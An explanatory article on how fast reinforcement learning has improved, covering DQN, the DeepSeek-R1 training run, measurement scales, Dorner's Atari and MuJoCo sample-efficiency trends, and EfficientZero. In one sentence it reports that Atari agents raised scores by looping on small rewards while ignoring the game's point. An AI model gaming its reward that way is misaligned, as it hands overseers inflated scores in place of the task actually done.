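# How fast reinforcement learning is improving, and whether the pace is increasing

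## What reinforcement learning is and what counts as acceleration

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error in a game, simulator or task, called the environment. The agent tries an action, the environment returns a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. RL was one of the main methods used to build AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Plaat (2026) recounts the match in detail in *Learning to Play*. RL is also the basis of reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer.

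Results in RL have improved quickly by almost any measure. It is harder to say whether the improvement is accelerating, because the answer depends on the quantity measured and the scale used to plot it.

### The learning loop in one Atari game

Breakout is an Atari 2600 game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. People learn it quickly because they already know how a ball bounces. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes an agent that learns the game without that knowledge, using only the pixels, the paddle control and the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced this agent, the deep Q-network (DQN).

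DQN repeats a loop of four steps. It observes the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels; a single image would not show which way the ball is moving. It acts, by choosing a joystick position. Mostly it chooses the action for which it predicts the most future reward, but some of the time it chooses at random, so that it comes across moves it would otherwise never try. (In the 2013 experiments the share of random moves fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and stayed there.) It receives a reward, which in Atari is the change in the game score. Then it updates its predictions. The value it gave to its last action ought to match the reward it has just received plus the best value available from the new screen:

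target = reward + γ × (highest predicted value on the next screen)

The discount factor, γ, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent predicts a value of 5.0 for moving left, the move breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the best value on the next screen is 4.5. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 5.455. The prediction was 0.455 too low, so the update raises it a little. After millions of corrections, credit for a broken brick spreads back to the paddle moves that set up the shot. Kumaran and Hassabis report that DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced behind it and knocked out bricks from the back.

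An agent's behaviour determines what it learns from next, so a mistake can perpetuate itself. If the agent favours moving left, for example, its new experience is mostly of the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues addressed this by storing the most recent million frames and training the agent on random samples from them. Performance was much worse without this stored experience.

The "deep" in deep RL refers to the deep neural network, a stack of adjustable layers, that the agent uses to predict values. A table with one entry per situation would be far too large, because the Atari's working memory has 1,024 bits and the number of possible states therefore has 309 digits. Earlier systems relied on features that programmers designed by hand. DQN used a network that learns its own features from the pixels and outputs a predicted value for every available action. What it learns on one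 screen carries over to similar ones.

### Agents trained from scratch, and language models

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 RL papers and found that the field has split into two branches, one focused on language models and the other on agents for specific domains. Progress means something different in each branch.

A DQN starts with random weights, so everything it can do in Breakout comes from RL. A copy trained on Breakout can do nothing else. Researchers used the same design and training settings for every game but trained a new copy on each one.

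A language model learns a great deal before RL begins. Its developer first pretrains it, adjusting it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. RL comes afterwards and has a different objective. Under the definitions in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), pretraining raises the probability of existing text, while RL raises the expected reward of answers the model writes itself. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program computes that reward by comparing an answer with the known solution or running code against tests. The loop is the same as in Breakout. In the formulation that *DéjàQ* (2026) uses, each token is an action, and the text so far corresponds to the screen.

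The Chinese company DeepSeek documented one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question, and a rule-based checker graded them. Training then weighted each answer by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the group's average. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run.

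Pretraining loss gives a partial check on how much of a reasoning model's ability comes from RL, because it does not depend on the RL stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gap to RL. Some of the gap probably comes from inference compute, the computation used each time a model runs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier RL, more inference compute and long written reasoning all arrived within the same few months. DeepSeek's training run also shows how hard their effects are to separate, because accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the company doubled the maximum answer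 length.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes methods other than pretraining as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining creates. The arithmetic of the DeepSeek method gives this view some support. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, each answer's score equals the average, so the question doesn't move the model towards the right answer. This kind of RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. The gain from RL could still be large, but a better pretrained model can make the same RL training look more effective.

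### A common scale for games

Averaging raw scores across Atari games makes no sense, since the human reference player scores about 30 in Breakout and about 69,600 in Private Eye. Researchers rescale each game so that random play is 0% and the human is 100%:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play averages 1.7 points and the professional human tester averages 30.5, according to the standard reference values that *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints. An agent that averages 16.1 points therefore gets (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 14.4 / 28.8, or 50%. Agent57, the DeepMind system presented by Badia, Piot and colleagues in *Agent57* (2020), averaged 790.4 points, which gives 788.7 / 28.8, or about 2,740%. A negative result means the agent did worse than random play.

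A score of 2,740% doesn't necessarily mean "27 times as good as a person". Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human baseline may underestimate what people can do. Some games also leave little room above the human score. In Pong, where a player wins by at most 21 points, the human reference is a margin of 14.6 and random play loses by 20.7, so a perfect agent reaches only 118%. Agents can also raise their scores while ignoring what a human would take to be the point of the game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that do this by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards.

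### Growth, acceleration and jumps

A rate of progress is the change in a measure divided by the time it took, and one can express the change as an amount added or as a multiple. Under exponential growth the multiple is constant, which makes the doubling time constant too:

doubling time = elapsed time × log 2 / log(new value / old value)

Acceleration means that the rate of improvement, measured on a stated scale, is rising. On a scale that measures improvement in multiples, this means the doubling time gets shorter. The two series below each have one reading a year.

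| Year | Series A | Doubling time over the past year | Series B | Doubling time over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 12 months | 200 | 12 months |
| 2 | 400 | 12 months | 600 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 800 | 12 months | 2,400 | 6 months |

Series A doubles at each step, adding 100, then 200, then 400, so it curves upwards on an ordinary chart. Because its doubling time is constant, it is growing fast but not accelerating in the sense that matters for most claims about AI. Series B does accelerate in that sense, because it multiplies by 2, then 3, then 4. On a logarithmic scale, A becomes a straight line and B still curves upwards.

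A jump is different from acceleration. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological change, measures a jump in years of earlier progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. Real cases in AI are usually far smaller. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the example of computer chess, which in 2007 moved ahead by a little over five years of previous progress.

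After a jump, progress can continue at the old rate from a higher level, whereas a trend break changes the rate itself. Suppose a yearly measure reads 100, 200, 400 and then 1,600. These readings fit either case. If the next two are 3,200 and 6,400, the measure gained one extra year of progress, once, and went back to doubling annually. If they are 6,400 and 25,600, its doubling time has halved for as long as the new trend holds. AI Impacts' working rule is that one surprising point does not establish a faster trend, but two in a row do.

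A November 2026 dispute about pretraining raises the same issue. OpenAI had published the pretraining loss of its models since 2022, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In gw's *Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong replied with a null hypothesis, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was now getting the delayed gains all at once. The second line is fitted to only nine months of data, so its slope cannot rule this out.

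### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Suppose a model's accuracy on a test rises from 50% to 75% to 87.5% in successive years. Progress is slowing if measured in percentage points, because the gain falls from 25 to 12.5. It is steady if measured by the error rate, which halves each year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%. The odds of a correct answer go from 1:1 to 3:1 to 7:1, first tripling and then growing by a factor of about 2.3. Progress therefore also slows on a logarithmic scale of odds, but less sharply than in percentage points.

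The same data can therefore show steady or slowing progress depending on the scale, and another scale could make progress appear to accelerate. Models rank in the same order on all these scales, but the sizes of the gaps between them differ. Percentage scores also cannot exceed 100%, so progress on them must eventually slow however fast the models improve.

A similar problem arises with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon goes from one hour to two to four over equal periods, the gain in hours grows while the doubling time stays constant. Epoch AI takes the logarithm before testing for acceleration, so a straight line represents ordinary exponential growth. An exponential curve on that axis would mean doubly exponential growth in hours, which is a much stronger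 claim. Claims that progress is "exponential" or "accelerating" should therefore specify the axis.

### What to hold fixed

An agent's score depends on its algorithm, the number of samples it gets (steps of interaction with the environment, usually counted in frames in Atari) and the amount of computation its developers use. If none of these is held constant, a record score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better algorithm and how much from more samples or computation. So researchers fix one quantity and measure how another changes.

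*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) fixes a score and compares how many samples algorithms need to reach it. If an algorithm needs S samples, its sample efficiency is 1/S. An algorithm that reaches the score in 50 million frames instead of 200 million is four times as efficient, which is two doublings. Dorner prefers this to comparing scores because it is unclear whether twice the score is twice as good, whereas needing twice the samples for the same score means half the efficiency. The doubling time can differ between an easy target score and a hard one.

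Researchers can also give every agent the same number of samples, such as 200 million frames, and compare the scores. This shows how much more better methods learn from the same experience, but it again leaves unclear what a doubled score means. Samples must also be counted consistently. Many Atari agents choose an action only every fourth frame, and Machado and colleagues recommend counting the skipped frames too. They also warn against measuring training by the number of games played, because in many games a better player survives longer and so gets more training from each game.

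Neither approach controls for compute. An agent can use fewer samples by having a larger network or by training on each sample several times, so it looks more efficient even though it takes more compute to train. Comparing agents at equal compute avoids this problem. This matters a great deal for language models, because a developer can raise a model's score by running RL for longer.

The record of RL progress can be read as steady improvement, acceleration, or a one-time gain. Steady improvement is exponential, with a roughly constant doubling time, as in Dorner's estimates of 10 to 18 months for sample efficiency on Atari. Acceleration means that the rate itself has risen. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has climbed almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when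 reasoning models appeared and developers began using more RL. The third reading is that developers quickly raised RL compute from very little to near the scale of pretraining, which lifted results above the old trend once. On this reading, progress should return to its earlier rate when that increase runs out.

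## Atari scores and sample needs from 2015 to 2020

In February 2021, Florian Dorner, then at ETH Zurich, published the main systematic study of how fast RL is improving, covering the years from DQN to mid-2020. He measured progress in samples because they are scarce outside simulators. A single Atari simulator can produce more than 6,000 frames a second, about 100 times the speed of the real console, and researchers can run hundreds at once. A physical robot is slow, breaks easily and costs money while it learns. An algorithm that reaches an old score with fewer samples might therefore help robotics much more than one that sets a record by using more simulated frames.

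### How the study measured the pace

Dorner measured Atari performance by the median human-normalized score across 57 games, because a few games with enormous scores dominate the mean. He set fixed targets using the scores of four earlier agents, starting with DQN. From published training curves, which plot an agent's score against the number of frames it has seen, he read how many frames each algorithm needed to first reach a target. Thirteen algorithms had curves detailed enough for this. He did not rerun any of them, because reproducing RL results is difficult and slow.

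Next he tracked the record, meaning the fewest frames any algorithm had needed so far. Each new publication adds one point at the record as of its publication date, even if it did not improve on that record, so a series of papers that don't beat the record flattens the trend. Finally he plotted the record on a logarithmic scale and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time of sample efficiency.

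Rainbow, an agent that combined six improvements to DQN, matched DQN's best median score after 7 million frames (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017). If DQN needed its full 200 million frames to reach that score, Rainbow was 28.6 times as sample-efficient, a gain of 4.8 doublings. DQN's results on most of the 57 games date from February 2015 and Rainbow's from October 2017, 32 months later, so sample efficiency doubled about every 6.6 months. Dorner's fitted doubling time for this target is longer, at 10.8 months, perhaps because his data continue past 2018, when the record stopped falling. DQN may also have reached its best score before the end of its training, which would make the 6.6-month estimate too short.

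### Doubling times on Atari

The table gives the doubling time of sample efficiency, in months, for each of the four target scores. The main fit is the one described above. The "record-breakers only" fit includes only papers that set a record. The two calendar fits track the record continuously over time, so their results depend on the chosen end date. The median scores in the second column are the ones Hessel and colleagues list.

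| Target: the score of | Median score | Main fit | Record-breakers only | Calendar fit to Nov 2019 | Calendar fit to Aug 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 10.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 117% | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 151% | 15.4 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 164% | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

The main fit gives the headline range of 10 to 18 months. All four methods give between 8 and 12 months for the DQN target, so that estimate is fairly reliable. The C51 estimate is nearly worthless because C51 appeared in 2017, few later algorithms had usable curves that reached its score, and the record at that level changed only once in three years. A fit to one quick improvement gives 1.2 months, while a fit that also counts the long wait afterwards gives 42.6 months.

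No new record appeared between November 2019 and August 2020, and including those nine months lengthened the DQN estimate from 10.4 to 12.2 months (last two columns). With a series this short, an analyst could report a slowdown or a speed-up just by choosing the end date.

### How many more frames the record agents used

While some researchers were cutting the number of frames an agent needs, others were giving their agents far more. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game. Agent57, in March 2020, used 90 billion, and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) puts the point at which it had passed the human benchmark in all 57 games at 78 billion. The doubling time follows from the formula for exponential growth:

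- growth factor: 90 billion / 200 million = 450
- number of doublings: log 450 / log 2 = 8.8
- elapsed time: February 2015 to March 2020, or 61 months
- doubling time: 61 / 8.8 = 6.9 months

At the console's 60 frames a second, this is a rise from 38.6 days of continuous play to 47.6 years. (Dorner's text mistakenly gives the first figure in hours.) Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, objects to setting records this way. Fan rounds Agent57's total up to 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of play, which was longer than Atari games had existed. Fan wants researchers to compete within 200 million frames instead.

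The number of frames grew quickly until 2018 and more slowly afterward. By March 2018 an agent called Ape-X had reached 22.8 billion frames, a 114-fold increase in 37 months, or a doubling every 5.4 months. The remaining fourfold increase took another two years, or about 12 months per doubling. Most of the increase came when researchers learned to run many simulators in parallel, and growth slowed once they had done so.

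Parallel simulators also explain why training times fell while frame counts rose. Dorner compared how many frames per second four agents processed, relative to DQN. The median scores come from the Ape-X, Rainbow and MuZero papers.

| Agent | Date | Frames per game | Training time | Speed relative to DQN | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Feb 2015 | 200 million | 9.5 days | 1 | 79% |
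| Ape-X | Mar 2018 | 22.8 billion | 5 days | 217 | 434% |
| R2D2 | Sep 2018 | 37.5 billion | 5 days | 356 | 1,921% |
| MuZero | Nov 2019 | 20 billion | 12 hours | 1,900 | 2,041% |

DQN ran on one graphics processor (GPU), and at its speed 90 billion frames would have taken nearly 12 years. Ape-X, from *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018), ran 360 copies of the agent, each playing on its own processor core at about 139 frames a second. The copies sent their experience to a shared memory, from which a single GPU learned. MuZero used tens of Google's specialised chips.

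### How much of the score came from extra frames

In Dorner's fitted trends, the record median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and about every 23 months among agents that trained on exactly 200 million frames. He infers that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples.

The unrestricted record gained 1.0 doubling a year, and the restricted record gained 12/23, or 0.52. Better algorithms and extra compute can explain the restricted gains, but extra frames cannot. He attributes the difference of 0.48 doublings a year to the additional frames used by the unrestricted agents.

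The split is rough, as he acknowledges, because each line is based on few points. Comparing only the first and last agents gives a different split. MuZero scored 2,041% with 20 billion frames, and a version restricted to 200 million frames scored 731%. Starting from DQN's 79%, scores doubled every 12 months with the extra frames and every 18 months without them, so extra samples would account for about a third of the growth rate.

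Even better data would not let us split the progress neatly between better algorithms and more frames, because an algorithm has to be able to use the extra frames. DQN's training curve gives little reason to think that billions more frames would have raised its score much. So some of the progress that seems to come from more frames also required better algorithms, and the 200-million-frame trend leaves that contribution out.

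### Techniques that made each sample count for more

Almost all the record-setting algorithms in the study were off-policy, meaning they can learn from experience that an earlier version of the agent collected. An on-policy algorithm has to collect fresh experience after each update. DQN, the standard off-policy example, keeps the last million frames in memory. It trains on a batch of 32 stored experiences for every 4 new ones, so it uses each experience 8 times on average.

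**Prioritized replay.** DQN draws experiences from memory at random, including many that it has nothing left to learn from. Prioritized replay draws an experience more often if the agent's last prediction for it was badly wrong. With the exponent of 0.5 that Rainbow used, an experience with ten times the error is drawn about three times as often. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) found that agents with this change matched the final level of an otherwise identical agent in 38% to 47% of the training time, depending on the variant and on how the scores were averaged. Sample efficiency therefore slightly more than doubled.

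**Double Q-networks.** DQN's target uses the highest predicted value on the next screen, and the highest of several noisy predictions tends to be too high. Suppose three actions are all worth 5.0, and the network predicts 4.6, 5.1 and 5.6. DQN takes 5.6, learns a value 0.6 too high, and passes the error back to earlier screens. Double DQN uses one network to choose the action and a second to estimate that action's value. If the second network's errors differ from the first's, it won't tend to overrate the chosen action. In practice the second network is an older copy of the first, so the correction is only partial. The median score at 200 million frames still rose from 79% to 117%.

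**Multi-step targets.** In the Breakout example, DQN looked one reward ahead and then relied on its own prediction. An agent can use several real rewards before it falls back on the prediction:

target = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ × (highest predicted value three steps later)

Rainbow used three steps, as here. News of a broken brick then travels back three moves in one update instead of three.

**Distributional methods.** DQN predicts only the average future reward, so it gives the same value to an action that always brings 5 points and one that brings 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise. C51, the first distributional agent in the study, predicts a probability for each of 51 possible totals, spaced evenly from −10 to +10, so each sample corrects a whole distribution. It reached a median of 164% in the tests by Hessel and colleagues, the best of the single improvements they compared.

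Rainbow combined these four with two others: a "dueling" network, which estimates separately how good a position is and how much better each action is than the rest, and adjustable noise inside the network, which replaces DQN's random moves for exploration. Its median was 223%. Hessel and colleagues also tested the agent with one component removed at a time. Removing prioritized replay or multi-step targets hurt most, and the full agent beat both of those reduced versions in 53 of the 57 games. Removing double Q-learning or the dueling network made little difference to the median. The researchers suspect that Rainbow's cap of 10 on predicted rewards already limited the overestimates that double Q-learning corrects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Rainbow as a diagnosis of DQN, in which each component repairs a different fault. That fits the overall result, though two of the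 repairs were nearly redundant in combination.

**Parallel actors and memory.** Ape-X sacrificed sample efficiency to save time. Its parallel players produced about 12,500 experiences a second while its learner processed about 9,700, so it used each experience less than once on average, compared with 8 times in DQN. R2D2 kept the parallel players and added a recurrent network, which acts as a short-term memory by carrying information from one screen to the next. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues report in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that R2D2 quadrupled the previous record.

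**Learned world models.** A model-based agent learns to predict the results of its actions, so it can try out moves without playing them. Earlier model-based agents for Atari predicted every pixel of the next screen, so most of the modelling effort went to details that don't affect the score. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which predicts only the reward, the value of the position and the likely best move. MuZero turns the recent screens into an internal code, uses that code and a possible action to predict the next code, and repeats. Before choosing a move in Atari, it runs 50 of these simulations and favours the actions it tried most often in them. Training moves the network's first guess at the best move closer to the result of the search.

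The 200-million-frame version of MuZero also searches old games again with its latest network, which produces better training targets from the same experience. It scored 731%, compared with 431% for LASER, the best earlier agent at that number of frames. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much planning contributed in Ms. Pac-Man by replacing MuZero's training objective with ordinary Q-learning and turning off the search. The agent learned much more slowly and levelled off at a far lower score. This direct comparison covered only one game, but it kept most of the rest of the system fixed.

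**Auxiliary objectives.** Agents learn to control a simulated robot with far fewer samples if they receive its exact state instead of camera images. This suggests that agents use much of their experience to learn to interpret images. Researchers therefore gave agents a second task that requires no reward. Some agents had to compress each image and reconstruct it. *CURL* (2020) trained its agent to produce similar internal codes for two altered versions of the same image, such as two crops. The agent can then learn about vision from every frame, including the many in which it scores nothing.

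Some of the largest gains came from changing the settings of existing algorithms. Researchers retuned Rainbow to learn from only 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, mainly by updating the network more often for each new sample. Dorner reports that this improved its sample efficiency in this range more than tenfold, which equals about three years of progress at the trend rate of one doubling every 11 months. These agents are not in the DQN-level trend above, because researchers tested them on only 26 of the games and with far fewer frames. But they raise the possibility that part of the measured progress reflects researchers starting to care about sample efficiency.

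### Simulated robots

Dorner repeated the exercise on control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies have to walk, run or balance. The agent sets continuous forces at the joints instead of choosing a joystick position. In the state-based tasks, it receives the exact state of the simulation. In the pixel-based tasks, which come from the DeepMind Control Suite and are scored from 0 to 1,000, it receives only images. Dorner estimated a doubling time for at least two target scores on each task. The table shows the doubling times, in months, for the lowest and highest targets.

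| Task | Input | Targets | Lower target | Higher target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | State | 1,000 and 3,000 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| Ant (four legs) | State | 1,000 and 3,000 | 16.4 | 11.6 |
| Walker2D | State | 1,000 and 3,000 | 14.6 | 10.9 |
| HalfCheetah | State | 2,000 and 6,000 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Humanoid | State | 2,000 and 6,000 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Walker Walk | Pixels | 400 and 800 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
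| Cheetah Run | Pixels | 400 and 800 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | Pixels | 400 and 800 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Finger Spin | Pixels | 400 and 800 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

Doubling times on state-based tasks range from 5 to 24 months and average 11, about the same as on Atari. On pixel-based tasks they range from 4 to 9 months and average 5. This gap is weak evidence that learning from images was improving twice as fast. The Control Suite dates only from 2018, so the pixel-based trends cover about two and a half years. They also start from a weak early agent, D4PG, and many of the later papers were aimed specifically at sample efficiency.

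On all five state-based tasks, the doubling time is shorter for the harder target. A plausible reason is that early algorithms could eventually reach an easy score, which left later ones less room to improve, whereas they might have needed an enormous number of samples to reach a hard one. On Atari and Cheetah Run, however, doubling times are longer for the higher targets. The rate of progress in sample efficiency therefore depends on the task and the target score.

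The short doubling times can't last. Dorner extended the Walker Walk trend and found that an agent would reach a score of 400 after a single sample within six and a half years, in 2027. At 4.5 months per doubling, sample efficiency would double 17 times in those 78 months, enough to reduce a requirement of roughly 100,000 samples to one. But one sample contains only the result of one action at one instant, and an agent almost certainly can't learn to walk from that. The exponential trend must end before then, probably first on tasks that agents already learn quickly. A later slowdown on an old benchmark could then mean that the benchmark leaves little room for improvement, even if research is moving as fast as before.

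### The stall of 2016 and the burst of 2017

The Atari record advanced unevenly. Double DQN, prioritized replay and the dueling network all appeared in 2015, and the best combination of them had a median of 172% at 200 million frames. C51 followed about 20 months later, in July 2017, with 178% in its original paper. Rainbow reached 223% in October 2017. The record grew by 0.05 doublings in the first 20 months and 0.33 in the next three, so its monthly growth rate rose more than fortyfold.

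A trend break fitted in late 2017 would have shown a sharp acceleration, but the faster rate did not last. Rainbow and the distributional agents that soon followed might even have met AI Impacts' rule that two surprising results in a row indicate a faster trend. But the record only nearly doubled in the 23 months from Rainbow to LASER, in September 2019, which is almost exactly the long-run rate at 200 million frames. Dorner found no improvement in sample efficiency on the full set of 57 games in 2020, when the record still dated from 2018.

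He suggests that researchers had used up the easy improvements by the end of 2015, and that distributional methods made new ones possible. Rainbow's component tests support this only in part. Removing the distributional component made no visible difference during the first 40 million frames, and Rainbow had matched DQN's score after 7 million. The speedup in reaching that score therefore came mostly from other components, above all prioritized replay, from 2015, and multi-step targets, which date from the 1980s. Distributional learning mattered later in training, mainly in games where the agent was already near or above human level. Some of the 2017 burst probably came from combining methods that researchers already had.

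The study fits one constant rate to each series and doesn't test whether the rate changed. Such a test would have had little statistical power because there were only a handful of record-setting results, some more than a year apart. The Atari data are consistent with a steady exponential trend made up of bursts and stalls, and they show no sign of a lasting acceleration. A claim of lasting acceleration in a similar series would require a faster pace that lasts through several bursts and stalls.

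### What could bias the estimates

Published curves are convenient but noisy data. A fluctuating score can reach the target early by luck, and one such result can remain the record for years. Dorner also noticed that the curves rarely reached the maximum scores reported in the same papers. The gap was second-largest for DQN, the starting point of the trend, which may make later progress look bigger than it was. He also could not tune the older algorithms for sample efficiency. If their designers cared only about the final score, the early part of the trend overstates how many samples those algorithms would have needed with such tuning. He thinks this effect was not very large, because the fitted lines don't fall systematically below the early results.

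Other omissions bias his estimate in different directions. He had no training curve for MuZero, which would probably have made recent progress look faster. He counted only the samples used to train the final agent, not those researchers used while designing and tuning it. He also measured progress only on tasks that agents could already do. Succeeding at a new task may be a bigger advance than halving the samples needed for an old one, but it has no doubling time, because the number of samples the earlier algorithm would have needed is unknown or infinite.

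Median scores do not show how an agent performs on the hardest games. MuZero's median was more than 20 times the human reference, yet it beat that reference in only 51 of the 57 games, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster*. DeepMind (2020) reports that MuZero and R2D2 were far below human level at the fifth percentile, which covers games like Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must explore at length before it scores. Agent57 was the first agent to pass the human benchmark in every game, an advance that a trend in medians does not measure.

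All three benchmarks are popular simulations. Researchers tend to gather where progress is quick, so progress on the average RL task may have been slower. Dorner looked for a similar record on physical robots but found too few results to compile one. The most popular of three robot benchmarks had only 31 citations, and only one of the citing papers reported a result on it.

### Comparison with image classification

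Dorner modelled his method on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which also fixed a level of performance but counted compute instead of samples. The target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that names the right object among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. Dorner relied on published curves, but Hernandez and Brown trained most of the models themselves. They calculated each model's training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data. By 2019 the most efficient model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the target, so the compute requirement halved every 16 months. With a harder accuracy target, it halved every 17 months.

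AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have cut the measured improvement from 44-fold to 30-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that fixed-target estimates for image classification can vary about tenfold with the difficulty of the target. Using a model fitted to about a hundred vision systems, it puts the doubling time for efficiency at 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The average doubling times for Atari and state-based tasks, about a year, fall well inside that interval.

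Hernandez and Brown also give two RL examples with much faster rates. AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at Go a year later with 8 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every 4 months. OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 agent with 5 times less compute after two months, a doubling every 25 days. (OpenAI's summary of the paper gives the gap as three months, which would make the doubling time 39 days.) In each case a single team was improving its own recent system, and Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing these rates with those of a whole field over several years.

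Samples and compute are different measures, so an 11-month doubling in sample efficiency is not necessarily faster progress than a 16-month halving in compute. Rainbow allows a fair comparison because all the DQN variants that Hessel and colleagues ran took about 10 days for 200 million frames on one GPU, with less than 20% variation. Rainbow reached DQN's score in 7 million frames, which cut the training time to under 10 hours. Agents tuned to learn from two hours of play did not save compute in this way. Dorner cites one that used 32 times as much compute per sample; if it needed a tenth as many samples, its total compute would have roughly tripled.

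## Whether those trends held after 2020

Dorner's data end in August 2020, when the sample-efficiency record on the full set of 57 Atari games was two years old. The only progress he saw that year was among agents trained on very few frames. The main test for these agents is Atari 100k, a benchmark from March 2019. An agent gets 100,000 steps to learn each of its 26 games. Each step lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play. This is close to the roughly two hours of practice that the human tester had before setting the reference scores.

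The 26 games are easier than the full set of 57 because the selection excludes games that need advanced exploration. After its usual 200 million frames, DQN has a median score of 96% on the 26 games and 79% on all 57.

### How EfficientZero reached human-level scores

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human reference on Atari 100k. Its median score was 109% of the human level and its mean was 194%, compared with 42% and 70% for SPR, the best earlier agent. EfficientZero beat the human in 14 of the 26 games. A few very high scores inflate its mean. It scored 414 points in Breakout, which is 1,432% of the human level, and that game alone accounts for 55 of the mean's 194 percentage points.

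Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero by making three changes to MuZero, the DeepMind agent that plans its moves using a learned model of the game. MuZero reached a median of only 23% on this budget.

EfficientZero's most important change was to give the model more to learn from. MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, values and moves, which amount to a few numbers per step. EfficientZero also trains the model to predict an internal representation of the next screen, which it compares with the representation it computes from the real screen. These representations contain at least a few hundred numbers, so every frame gives detailed feedback, even if the agent scores nothing. SPR already used a similar comparison, but it did not plan ahead with its model.

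EfficientZero also predicts rewards in a different way. If a Pong player isn't moving and the ball is heading past the paddle, it is easy to see that the player will lose the point and hard to say on which frame. MuZero predicts the reward for each step separately, and the errors add up over a long plan. EfficientZero predicts the total over the next k steps, called the value prefix:

value prefix = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₖ₋₁

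The last change deals with stale experience. The real rewards in a multi-step target come from a stored game, which a much weaker version of the agent may have played. EfficientZero uses fewer real rewards from older games and estimates the rest by searching again with its current network from the point where those rewards end. In the game Up'n Down, this reduced the targets' average error from 0.657 to 0.569.

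Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn to see how much it contributed.

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without the comparison of codes | 88% | 34% |
| Without the value prefix | 148% | 55% |
| Without the correction for old games | 147% | 84% |
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |

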